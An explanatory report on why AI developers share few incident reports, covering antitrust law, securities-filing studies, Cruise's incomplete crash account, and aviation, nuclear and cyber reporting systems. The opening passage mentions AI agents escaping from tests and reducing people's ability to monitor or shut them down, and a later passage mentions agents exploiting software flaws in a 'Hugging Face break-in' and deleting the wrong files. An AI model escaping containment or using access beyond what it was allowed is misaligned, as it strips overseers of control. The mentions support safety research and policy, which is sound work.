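The listed risks include AI that substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, contain or shut it down. Reports of agents escaping from tests would probably qualify. Reports of a sycophantic chatbot or the deletion of a television season's finished edit would not, unless some more serious danger was involved. The bill also deals only with antitrust law, so a plaintiff who claimed that an AI system had injured them could still demand the reports companies had exchanged. In the five-firm example, the bill would lower only one part of the cost of 4.

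In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber-attacks, and in 2015 Congress passed a law exempting such sharing. An article in Just Security argues that companies needed the law because an agency's statement could not protect them from private lawsuits. The 2015 law covers traditional cyber-security but not most AI risks.

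In September 2026, a broader argument about slowing AI development drew more attention than this narrower one. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, including an antitrust exemption that would let companies coordinate their pace. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an exemption. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion.

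Three days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down development. The case does not concern incident sharing, but it gives company lawyers a new reason for caution. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on executives' public statements. They cite Amodei's remark that some safety conversations would need a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk.

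Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) in November opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law, although many would welcome guidance from the agencies that enforce it. However, they were asked about slowing or coordinating releases, and sharing a description of a fault is easier to defend. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

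### Competition law in the European Union

EU law prohibits both agreements and exchanges of information that restrict competition. An arrangement is exempt if it brings real improvements, consumers get a fair share of them, the restriction is necessary and enough competition remains. A pool of incident reports could meet these conditions, but the companies would have to judge this themselves and defend their judgement if the European Commission disagreed.

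The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a chapter on sustainability agreements but none on AI safety. They treat sharing future product features that matter to consumers as one of the more serious kinds of information exchange between competitors. An incident report on a model still in testing could reveal such features, but a report on a released product usually would not. Companies with a new kind of question can ask the Commission for informal guidance.

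In both the United States and Europe, competition law explains the lack of private discussions between companies better than the lack of public reports, because a company can publish an incident on its own website without any agreement with others. If competition law were the main obstacle, companies would publish many reports even if they discussed few incidents privately. They publish few, which suggests that concerns about liability, reputation and secrecy matter more.

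### How little reaches the public record

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about their important risks, so their filings offer one way to measure what they disclose. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved 21 listed companies, and searched each company's filings from the 12 months after each incident. The companies specifically identified only four incidents. For three more, they mentioned a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or an investigation.

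| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence of it | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about a similar technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

*Filings after 307 AI incidents, from Chincholikar and Chawla.*

The general language was often only loosely relevant, and matched both the technology and the kind of harm for just 84 incidents. To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents in the last two groups and found no missed disclosures.

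These figures do not show that companies hid 300 incidents. The database relies on press coverage, so all of these incidents were already public. American law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and most of the incidents were probably too small to matter to investors in Alphabet or Meta, which account for more than half of the sample. A company that explained an incident on its website, but not in a filing, also counts as silent. Chincholikar and Chawla found no evidence of lawbreaking or of withheld information.

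A larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), compared 1,901 incidents with the types of risk that the companies involved had named in their filings. The companies had disclosed the relevant type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

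This fits the logic of the five-firm example, since companies disclosed the risks that could cost them money and mostly left out those that fall on other people. However, the law requires them to write these disclosures for investors, so they may have left out the other risks more to follow the law than to keep them secret. Neither study can count the incidents and near misses that never reached the press, which companies can most easily keep to themselves.

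### Cruise's incomplete account of a crash

The robotaxi company Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, is the clearest case of a company leaving out information regulators needed. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

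Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. They played a video of the whole crash in meetings with regulators, though a poor internet connection interrupted it in some meetings. They did not point out the dragging, and Cruise also left it out of its first written reports to the federal road-safety regulator.

California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks after the crash, partly because it judged that the company had misrepresented the cars' safety. The chief executive resigned in November. In December Cruise dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it agreed to pay the federal regulator $1.5 million and, in a separate agreement with prosecutors, a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Its filings are among the few in Chincholikar and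 Chawla's sample that report a substantial financial effect, about $478 million.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. It did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators. Managers had been preoccupied with correcting news reports that wrongly blamed Cruise for the first collision. Concern for a company's reputation can therefore distort a report even if nobody decides to lie. Cruise had an interest in the firm's conclusions, but the firm also had access to the company's internal messages.

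Cruise suffered far more than it would have from a frank report of the dragging, although California also had doubts about the cars themselves. Penalties like these change the calculation in the five-firm example. If a firm faces a penalty of 20 when it is caught withholding a report, it does better to report and lose 4 once the chance of being caught exceeds 20%. A crash on a city street, with a victim and a video, is very likely to be discovered. But even a large penalty may have little effect on whether a company reports a near miss inside its own test environment, because outsiders are unlikely to find out about it.

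### When sharing serves a company's own interest

Contrary to the assumption in the example, a firm can gain when its report prevents an accident elsewhere, because the public may blame a whole industry for one company's mistake. In a 2008 study of the American chemical industry, Michael Barnett and Andrew King found that an accident at one company could lower the share prices of others. This damage became smaller after the industry set up Responsible Care, a programme of common safety and environmental standards that followed the 1984 Bhopal disaster.

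A shared reputation gives a firm a selfish reason to warn its rivals. If its report prevents an accident that would have caused it a loss of more than 4 through reduced public trust, the firm benefits from publishing even without a safe harbour. But concern for reputation can also discourage publishing, because news of a near miss could damage the whole industry. Firms in this position therefore have much more reason to warn one another privately than to tell the public.

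They may also protect the industry's reputation without becoming any safer. In an earlier study, King and Michael Lenox found that members of Responsible Care were reducing their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside it. The programme had no real penalties at the time, so a company could benefit from the programme's reputation and leave the work to others.

Economists have studied the incentives to share information most closely in cyber-security. In 2003 Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn modelled firms that could exchange information about attacks and defences. In their model, sharing let each firm reach the same level of security for less money. But without a further incentive, each firm preferred to take the others' information and withhold its own, as in the five-firm example.

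In a 2005 model of two competing firms, Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose found that sharing information was worth more when the firms sold similar products, so close rivalry did not have to prevent it. Larger firms also gained more from sharing. This suggests that the biggest AI developers, whose models do similar jobs, might benefit from exchanging reports. The similar accidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also suggest that these companies have weaknesses in common.

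Organisations often have more reason to withhold reports of AI accidents than of cyber-attacks, because a developer that reports an accident is usually describing its own mistake. A bank that warns other banks about a hacker is describing an attack by an outsider who threatens them all.

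## How incident-sharing systems are built

American aviation workers send more than 100,000 safety reports a year to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They do so even though a pilot who reports a near miss, like an AI developer who reports an incident, is often describing their own mistake.

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, and everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline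 told its own pilots about the incident, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

### One report through the aviation system

Suppose an airline captain misreads an instruction and flies 1,000 feet too low until the first officer notices. The captain, or anyone else involved, can report this on a form that takes about half an hour to complete. Of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695, flight attendants 1,302 and mechanics 260. Many people report to their employer first, and the airline forwards a copy. In its *Supporting Statement* on the programme, NASA expected about 126,000 aviation reports a year at 2025 rates, 107,100 of them forwarded by airlines.

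The form goes to NASA because the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, quotes a statement that the FAA recognised this power would discourage people from trusting the programme. NASA cannot punish the captain, and does not need the captain's name once it understands what happened.

Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The staff, who include experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, judge how urgent the report is and combine it with any others about the same event. If something is unclear, an analyst can phone the captain using the contact details on a separate strip of the form. NASA then returns the strip to the captain as a dated receipt, without keeping a copy. It removes anything else that could identify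 the people involved and finally destroys the original report.

The captain also gets limited immunity. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the regulator will not ask NASA who filed a report or use the report to punish anyone. It might still learn about the low flight from a controller and find that the captain broke a rule. Even then, it will not impose a fine or suspension if the captain meets four conditions:

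- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the captain was unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found the captain in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The captain can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

The returned strip supplies that proof. Unlike in the five-firm example, reporting is in the captain's own interest, because half an hour of paperwork may save the captain's licence.

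The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA sends accident reports, with names attached, to investigators and the FAA, and sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA. Drawing the line at accidents is sensible because investigators have wreckage and recordings to work from after a crash, while the only record of a near miss may be what the crew choose to tell.

When a report reveals a hazard that others could encounter, NASA alerts an organisation that can fix it. In 2023, for example, it passed on a warning about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway. NASA cannot order such changes. It issued 36 alerts in February 2026, about one for every 246 reports it received. Less than 20% of reports enter the searchable database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*,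 although NASA keeps a basic classification of them all.

ASRS reports can record confusion or tiredness that left no physical trace. But NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and once it has returned the identification strip, nobody can ask the reporter follow-up questions.

### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In 1977, the nuclear industry had a near miss similar to the one at Dulles, when a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The operators worked out what the conflicting instrument readings meant and prevented an accident. Nobody shared this experience with the operators at Three Mile Island, who faced a similar failure in 1979 and did not recognise it in time. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #9* argues that sharing the information might have prevented the meltdown.

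After Three Mile Island, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a voluntary industry body. Its early event-sharing programme drew mainly on the several thousand reports a year that plants had to file with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO staff looked for the significant ones, asked the utility for any missing details, and wrote a report for the other plants. The NRC's *Use of INPO SEE-IN Program* (1982) reminded utilities that they were required to assess outside events and include the relevant ones in staff training.

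INPO also sends teams to inspect plants. When inspectors find a serious gap, they document its causes and work with the plant to close it, INPO executive Jeff Place says in an interview, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), an international counterpart founded after Chernobyl, expects its members to carry out its recommendations. Its inspectors then check whether each plant's changes have been effective, according to WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)*. NASA does not follow up in this way, so an airline can read about a hazard without acting on it.

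Insurance premiums add financial pressure to operate safely. One mutual insurer, NEIL, covers essentially all nuclear plant property in the United States, according to Captive International's *nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed*. INPO rates each plant it inspects, and a poor rating can raise the plant's premium even if the plant has not had an accident.

Utilities accept all this partly because, like chemical companies, they share a reputation. They also expect inspection results to stay private. When the NRC answered a freedom-of-information request in 1984, it withheld INPO's evaluation reports completely. This privacy lets members be frank with inspectors, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the inspectors are strict enough.

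### Exchanging warnings about cyber-attacks

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) lets organisations in the same sector warn one another about attacks. American financial companies set up one of the first in 1999. If a bank discovers a malicious file attached to an email, it sends the centre the sender's address and a digital fingerprint of the file. The centre can remove the bank's name, mark how widely members may share the warning, and send it on in a form their security software can read. Other banks may then block the file within minutes.

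Such a warning is useful even if nobody knows why an employee at the first bank opened the attachment. An ISAC is therefore good at finding attacks that are still spreading, but much worse at explaining how an organisation's own decisions made it vulnerable. After the Hugging Face break-in, an ISAC could have quickly told other developers which software flaws the agents had used, but it would have had little reason to ask why OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June.

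Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, recommend a dedicated centre for AI, which would also collect near misses and AI-specific failures. The industry leaders, officials and other experts they consulted ranked information sharing second in importance among possible security projects. To stop companies from taking information without sharing any, Gekker and colleagues suggest charging membership fees or making access depend on contributions, as in the closed pool from the five-firm example.

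### Accident boards

Investigators discovered the earlier near miss at Dulles only after the TWA crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can demand documents, interview witnesses and examine wreckage without waiting for someone to volunteer information. It invites manufacturers and operators to contribute experts, which gives those organisations an early view of the evidence. The board publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone or write regulations. US law bars the use of its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

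A board can combine facts from several organisations, including facts each would have preferred to keep private. This takes a lot of work, and boards mostly investigate after someone has been harmed. The NTSB's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* lists 131 new safety recommendations, 14 of them urgent, and 1,436 completed investigative reports, which is fewer reports than NASA receives in a typical week.

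| System | Main source of information | Who can read the results | What it is best placed to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Individual aviation workers | Anyone, with names removed | How mistakes happen when no accident follows |
| INPO | Plants' event reports and visiting inspectors | Mainly its members | Whether each plant has applied the lessons |
| ISAC | Members' security staff | Mainly its members | Which attacks are spreading now |
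| NTSB | Its own investigators | Anyone | How several causes combined in a serious accident |

### The main design choices

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries to see which designs might suit general-purpose AI. Designers first choose whether a system is for learning or for punishment, since few systems do both. That decision affects most of the other design choices.

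A reporting rule that is too broad fills the system with trivial reports, and companies can avoid one that is vague. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers used unclear rules on disclosing defects to deny that particular faults concerned safety. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for exactly the faults the regulator had identified. Some state data-breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also stolen the key.

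An incident-sharing system can include near misses or accept only incidents that caused major harm. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm, so a system limited to major harm would have missed nearly all of them. But more reports mean more work, and the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, advises plants to set reporting thresholds so that staff can concentrate on the important incidents.

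**Mandatory and voluntary reports.** Most industries require organisations to report deaths and other severe harm, which are hard to hide, and invite them to report near misses voluntarily. For severe AI incidents, Wei and Heim suggest that the company file a short report soon after discovering the incident and complete it after investigating. This would let officials respond quickly without forcing engineers to guess at the cause.

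People tend to report problems to whoever sold them the product. In a European survey, 81% of consumers who had reported a faulty product had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a public authority. The deployer of an AI system may therefore hear about a fault long before its developer does. An incident-sharing system can collect more reports by opening several channels, but those channels need to be coordinated. In American cyber-security, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which overlap.

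In an anonymous reporting system, only the reporter knows who filed a report, while in a confidential one the recipient also knows but keeps it secret. Reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) are confidential at first, so that analysts can contact the reporter. They become anonymous when the analysts return the identification strip, the part of the form with the reporter's name and contact details. Legal protection also matters. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if lawyers could not obtain the reports for use in court.

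**Investigation and follow-up.** Somebody has to find out why an event happened, warn the organisations that face the same danger, and check that they have acted. INPO does all three for its members. NASA is good at warning organisations but has no power to check that they have acted, and the NTSB is strongest at finding out why an event happened.

### Turning a report into a shared procedure

Most people who benefit from an incident report never read it, but follow a procedure that someone wrote because of it. In 1981, for example, the FAA introduced the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight. According to NASA, the rule drew considerably on ASRS reports. Many similar reports of distracted crews showed a pattern that a single report could not have shown, and that a general rule could address.

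When companies share what they call best practice, they often take only this last step. A developer can advise others to require human approval before an agent deletes files, without revealing that its own agent once deleted the wrong ones. This is less risky for the developer than publishing an incident report, so companies may share procedures even when they refuse to share incidents.

A developer that receives a procedure without an account of the incident that led to it cannot tell which failure the procedure prevents, whether its own agents could fail in the same way, or when the procedure has become obsolete. Nuclear operators share both the procedure and its history. WANO's most important reports explain what contributed to an event and recommend changes, and the association prepares training material to help plants pass the lessons on to their staff.

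### Proposals for AI

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2024) recommend a system in which organisations must report certain incidents and can report others voluntarily, and members of the public can submit reports too. A central authority would set minimum requirements and a standard way of classifying incidents, which individual agencies could adapt. An independent board would investigate the most significant cases. Dixon and Frase also want governments to explore collecting technical data automatically.

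The proposal combines different kinds of reporting on the grounds that each misses something. Voluntary reporting in American healthcare, for instance, left gaps and produced data that researchers could not compare. The proposal does not specify which incidents organisations would have to report, and deciding this is much of the difficulty.

Wei and Heim also favour several reporting channels, which could include a confidential system for learning and a separate one that can lead to regulatory action. They recommend that governments and industry consider accepting near-miss reports from employees, users and outsiders, offering anonymity where reporters fear reprisals, and settling in advance how courts may use the reports. They present these as options and do not calculate whether the benefits would exceed the costs.

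In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator, consider running an anonymous database modelled on the ASRS. They also want governments to require companies to disclose severe incidents. They doubt that developers will voluntarily share near misses that could hurt their reputation, and conclude that some compulsory disclosure is probably necessary. Many of the paper's writers work in insurance and need incident data to set prices.

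Companies could still hide near misses from a regulator, but the aviation system avoids much of this problem by taking reports from individuals, so a pilot can write to NASA without the airline's permission. An AI equivalent that accepted reports directly from engineers, as Trout and colleagues suggest, would depend less on their employers' cooperation.

### Why AI is harder than aviation

The ASRS can be hard to copy, even in a similar industry. American railways have a confidential reporting system, also run by NASA, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. It operates through agreements with individual companies, so a company can prevent its workers from using it by not joining.

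AI engineers also have no equivalent of a pilot's licence. The FAA can encourage pilots to report incidents by promising not to suspend their licences, but a reporting system for AI incidents would need another incentive, such as protection from dismissal or lawsuits. The FAA also runs some of its other reporting programmes in partnership with trade unions, which barely exist at AI companies.

AI failures are harder to study than aviation incidents. A pilot usually knows when another aircraft has passed too close, but an AI agent can produce a plausible wrong answer that nobody notices. Even a visible failure may not happen again when somebody repeats the task. If an agent deletes the wrong files in one run out of 1,000, an investigator who repeats the task 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing the failure. Investigators therefore need more than a witness's written account. They also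 need the exact version of the model, its instructions and a log of what it did, and often only the developer or deployer has these.

Incident-sharing systems for AI also need to work quickly. An air accident investigation may take a year or more, but its findings will still be useful because aircraft of the same type will still be flying. AI companies, however, can change a product every week and withdraw the old version. Gekker and colleagues warn that information about a weakness may lose its value within months. Lessons about organisations should last longer. For example, a rule about who may stop a dangerous test still applies when the model changes.

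A hospital, a bank and a television studio may all use the same general-purpose AI model, but they answer to different regulators and describe harm in different terms. Wei and Heim compare this to pesticides, where farm workers, poison centres, doctors, laboratories and several government agencies each hold part of the information. Trout and colleagues suggest that a dedicated AI incident-reporting system should record general types of agent failure and leave the details to each industry's existing system. This would make reports easier to compare, but a hospital might still need the medical details to prevent the same mistake.

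Three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Anonymity therefore gives developers little protection, although it could still protect the many deployers. For developers, the nuclear industry's INPO may be a better guide than aviation's ASRS, because INPO's members know whose plant they are discussing and rely on keeping the discussion private.

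AI developers compete much more directly than nuclear utilities do. Place describes a similar difficulty with start-ups designing new reactors, which want to protect their designs. INPO is drawing up confidentiality agreements with some of them before they will talk. If nuclear companies become warier of sharing when they have valuable designs to protect, AI developers are likely to be at least as cautious.

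Finally, there is no agreed way to measure how much AI is used, so a count of incidents is a poor measure of risk. Reports to the ASRS fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020 because the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, not because flying became safer. Aviation can correct for this by dividing accidents or deaths by the amount of flying. Worldwide, there were 65 deaths per billion passengers in 2024 and 78 in 2025, according to Uniting Aviation's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. Even this measure can mislead over a single year. Fatal accidents became less frequent in 2025, but one crash killed 260 people.

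For AI, incident rates could be calculated per conversation, per completed task or per hour of work by agents, and each would give a different result. Suppose one developer reports 20 near misses and another reports 5. If the first developer's agents completed ten times as many tasks, its rate per task is 60% lower, assuming both developers reported every near miss. Trout and colleagues try to compare an index of incidents with an index of use, but they acknowledge biases in both. Without a common measure, a rise in reports could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that companies have become more honest.

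## Whether sharing reports reduces accidents

A system for sharing incident reports succeeds only if the organisations that read them have fewer accidents than they would have had without it. A researcher could test this by sending reports to a randomly chosen half of an industry and withholding them from the other half. Regulators would find it hard to justify hiding known dangers, so researchers have mostly used accident records to study whether organisations became safer after others failed.

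In theory, sharing reports should reduce accidents, because organisations learn from the firms they can see, and many failed firms have disappeared. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* describes how this produces false beliefs about good management. Suppose 100 cautious firms earn $1 million each. Another 100 take a dangerous shortcut, and 40 of them earn $2 million each while the other 60 go bankrupt. The shortcut earns only $0.8 million on average, but a newcomer who looks at the surviving firms will conclude that it doubles earnings. Reports from the 60 failed firms would correct this mistake.

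### Airlines and railways

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and lesser safety events from 1983 to 1997. They compared each airline's rate of these events with its record over the previous three years, allowing for its size, age and profits.

Airlines that had more events in the recent past went on to have slightly lower event rates, but variety in the causes of those events was associated with a larger reduction. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of recent events was associated with about 0.2 fewer events per 100,000 departures, and the same increase in the variety of their causes with about 1.7 fewer. The average rate was 4.1.

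One airline executive gave the researchers a possible reason. Within a year, one of the airline's pilots had taken off without de-icing the plane, and a maintenance crew had forgotten to replace covers on two engines, so the engines lost their oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline looked for a common cause and found that on-time departure was a key goal in its culture, so both the pilot and the crew had been in a hurry. If both accidents had involved de-icing, the airline might simply have blamed the pilots.

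The study provides much less evidence about whether airlines learn from one another. Airlines that flew many types of aircraft became safer as the industry accumulated miles, while those with few types did not. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that the first group learned from other airlines' experience, but acknowledge that better technology and new regulations could produce the same pattern. One version of their estimate implies that doubling the industry's total mileage would prevent about five events per 100,000 departures at airlines that averaged fewer than three, so industry mileage must reflect something besides learning.

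An airline can also fail to learn from another airline that flies the same aircraft. Haunschild and Sullivan mention that British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that Air France had not made the changes.

Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, found clearer evidence that railways learn from one another. They followed large American freight railways from 1975 to 2001 and measured accident costs per mile operated. Railways whose safety record was close to the level they aspired to learned mainly from their own experience, while those further from that level learned less from their own experience and more from other railways. If this holds generally, shared reports will have the least influence on organisations that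 consider their own record normal.

### Coal mines and rockets

*These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) examined whether American coal mines became safer after their own accidents and after disasters elsewhere. The sample covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents between 1983 and 2006. The estimates below come from BYU News' account of the study, *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster*.

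| Event | Where fatal accidents became less likely | Size of the fall | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident | The same mine | About 85% | Two years, then fading to nothing by about the fifth |
| Minor accident | The same mine | 7% | One year |
| Fatal accident | Any mine in the country | 2.5 to 3% | Stronger after three or four years, then fading |

The effect on other mines is small but would prevent far more fatal accidents. The industry had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5% fall would prevent roughly one a year. The 85% fall applies to a single mine, and Madsen puts the average mine's risk at one fatal accident every 250 years, so it would prevent less than a hundredth of an accident over two years. Even a weak response to other organisations' failures is therefore valuable if it occurs across a whole industry.

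Both estimates are uncertain. At the average rate, only seven or eight of the 938 accidents would have been followed by another at the same mine within two years. The true number was probably higher, because large mines have more accidents than small ones, but the 85% estimate depends on few events. The effect on other mines could come from anything that made the whole industry a little safer after a disaster. BYU News attributes the later strengthening of this effect to regulation.

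Madsen and Vinit Desai compared what organisations learned from successful and failed rocket launches. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they analysed more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail again. The researchers estimated that after one year, organisations retained 89% of what they learned from failures but only 34% of what they learned from successes. At those rates, organisations would retain 70% of what they learned from failures after three years, and 4% of what they learned from successes.

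These figures concern failures that nobody could overlook. Organisations learned poorly from near misses. In 2002 a piece of insulation broke off the space shuttle *Atlantis* during launch and damaged a booster, but the flight continued safely. NASA counted it as a success and did little to follow up. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) contrasts this with the major investigation after the loss of *Columbia*, which had also shed insulation. That investigation led to 29 recommendations.

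### A flaw in the usual method

Some of this apparent learning may be produced by the statistical method used to measure it. Researchers often estimate how an organisation's chance of failure changes with its running totals of past successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tried this method on simulated organisations that could not learn. Each made 1,000 attempts, with a 1% chance of failure every time. In most of the simulations, the estimates still showed that past failures had made the organisation safer.

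The reason becomes clear if the attempts are grouped by how many failures came before them. Every group except the last is a run of successes that ends in a failure, because each failure starts the next group. Within a group, the failure always comes when the total of successes is highest, so accumulated success appears to increase the danger. Each failure then appears to bring the danger back down. The method is also faulty because running totals drift over time, which makes chance patterns pass the usual significance tests too easily.

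Bennett and Snyder then studied American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. The usual method suggested that transplant centres learned a great deal from patients who died within a day of surgery. But when the researchers replaced the real outcomes with random ones, the apparent learning was twice as large.

They also used a more reliable method, checking whether a death changed the results of the next ten operations at the same centre. In nearly 112,000 transplants, they found no improvement. The risk in the first operation after a death was somewhat higher, perhaps because whatever had caused the death was still there. This test would miss slower improvements and lessons that one hospital learned from another.

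Bennett and Snyder include the airline, railway and rocket studies among their examples of research with similar methods. They do not claim that the findings are wrong, since each study has features that may reduce the error. The rocket study seems the most vulnerable to the error because it used running totals of both successes and failures. Haunschild and Sullivan counted only accidents from the previous three years, which is close to the remedy Bennett and Snyder recommend.

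Their paper won its journal's best paper award in 2026. The awards committee judged that, without such remedies, case studies are more informative than large statistical studies (quoted in Academy of Management, *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, 2026). Researchers who do fieldwork have generally found that organisations seldom learn from failure.

### Investigators and regulators

If organisations do learn from one another's accidents, they seem to need outside investigators or regulators to pass on the lessons. In *My Accident or Yours?* (2025), Dahlin and Baum returned to American freight railways between 1975 and 2001 and separated four ways of learning. A railway could analyse its own accidents, imitate how other railways had responded to theirs, adopt an outside investigator's recommendations, or follow new regulations. The railways learned more from other companies' accidents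 than from their own, and the lessons reached them through recommendations and regulations.

*No Firm Is an Island*, a study of large airlines around the world from 1981 to 2011, similarly found that how quickly airlines learned from failure depended on how strongly and actively industry oversight bodies monitored them. Both studies are observational, and strict oversight may coincide with other things that make an industry safer. They still suggest that accident boards and inspectors work better than a system that only circulates reports among companies.

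Outside investigators also often fail to get their recommendations adopted. Murphy, Parsley and colleagues (2025) traced rail safety reforms that investigators had recommended repeatedly after major accidents, in some cases for decades. They describe a cycle in which the industry opposed the reforms, the regulator did not act, Congress gave in and another disaster followed. The three large freight railways in the story did not dispute the findings.

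One of the reporters' cases is a 1980 derailment in Muldraugh, Kentucky, which released vinyl chloride, a flammable and cancer-causing gas. About 6,500 people had to leave the area. In 2023 another train carrying the same chemical derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The immediate causes were different: the reporters attribute the first derailment to defective track, while the second began with an overheated wheel bearing. The two accidents therefore show that a known hazard persisted, but not that railways ignored one particular repair for 43 years.

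These findings are compatible with Dahlin and Baum's. Dahlin and Baum estimated the average effect of all recommendations, while the journalists selected those that investigators had needed to repeat, which by definition had not worked.

### Confidential reporting on the railways

The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates rail safety, began a trial of confidential close-call reporting in 2007 with Union Pacific workers around North Platte, Nebraska. Workers could report a mistake without being disciplined for it. A team from unions, management and the regulator then looked for causes and proposed remedies. In 2012 the agency announced that one of the trial sites was moving 31% more railway cars between derailments than before, or 24% fewer derailments per car.

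Some improvement would have happened anyway. A paper by the International Center for Law & Economics (2026) cites federal figures showing that train accidents, excluding those at level crossings, fell from 4.139 per million miles in 2005 to 2.554 in 2025. A steady decline would be about 2.4% a year, or 6% over the two and a half years to the middle of the trial. The site therefore appears to have done better than the national trend, although the two measures differ and the national fall may have been uneven.

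The trial is weak evidence because it covered only one site, at a railway that had volunteered. It also changed how managers treated mistakes, which might have improved safety even if nobody had read the reports. Workers and managers at the site were learning from their own close calls, so the result does not show that a report from Nebraska prevented a derailment on another company's line.

### The fall in fatal airline accidents

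The most impressive figure comes from aviation, where the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which brings together American airlines, manufacturers, unions and regulators, began work in the late 1990s. Its members study past accidents, identify recurring causes and agree on remedies. The FAA attributes the fall to the team's work together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, so even the official claim does not credit sharing alone.

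Flying was already getting safer before NASA's reporting system existed, so a fall in accidents after a reporting programme starts does not by itself show that the programme caused it. In figures that Haunschild and Sullivan reproduce, American Airlines' accident rate fell from 24.8 per million departures in the late 1950s to 9.1 in the early 1970s, before the NASA system began, and to 3.8 by the early to mid-1980s. Fatal crashes are also so rare that one more or one fewer can change a decade's figures considerably.

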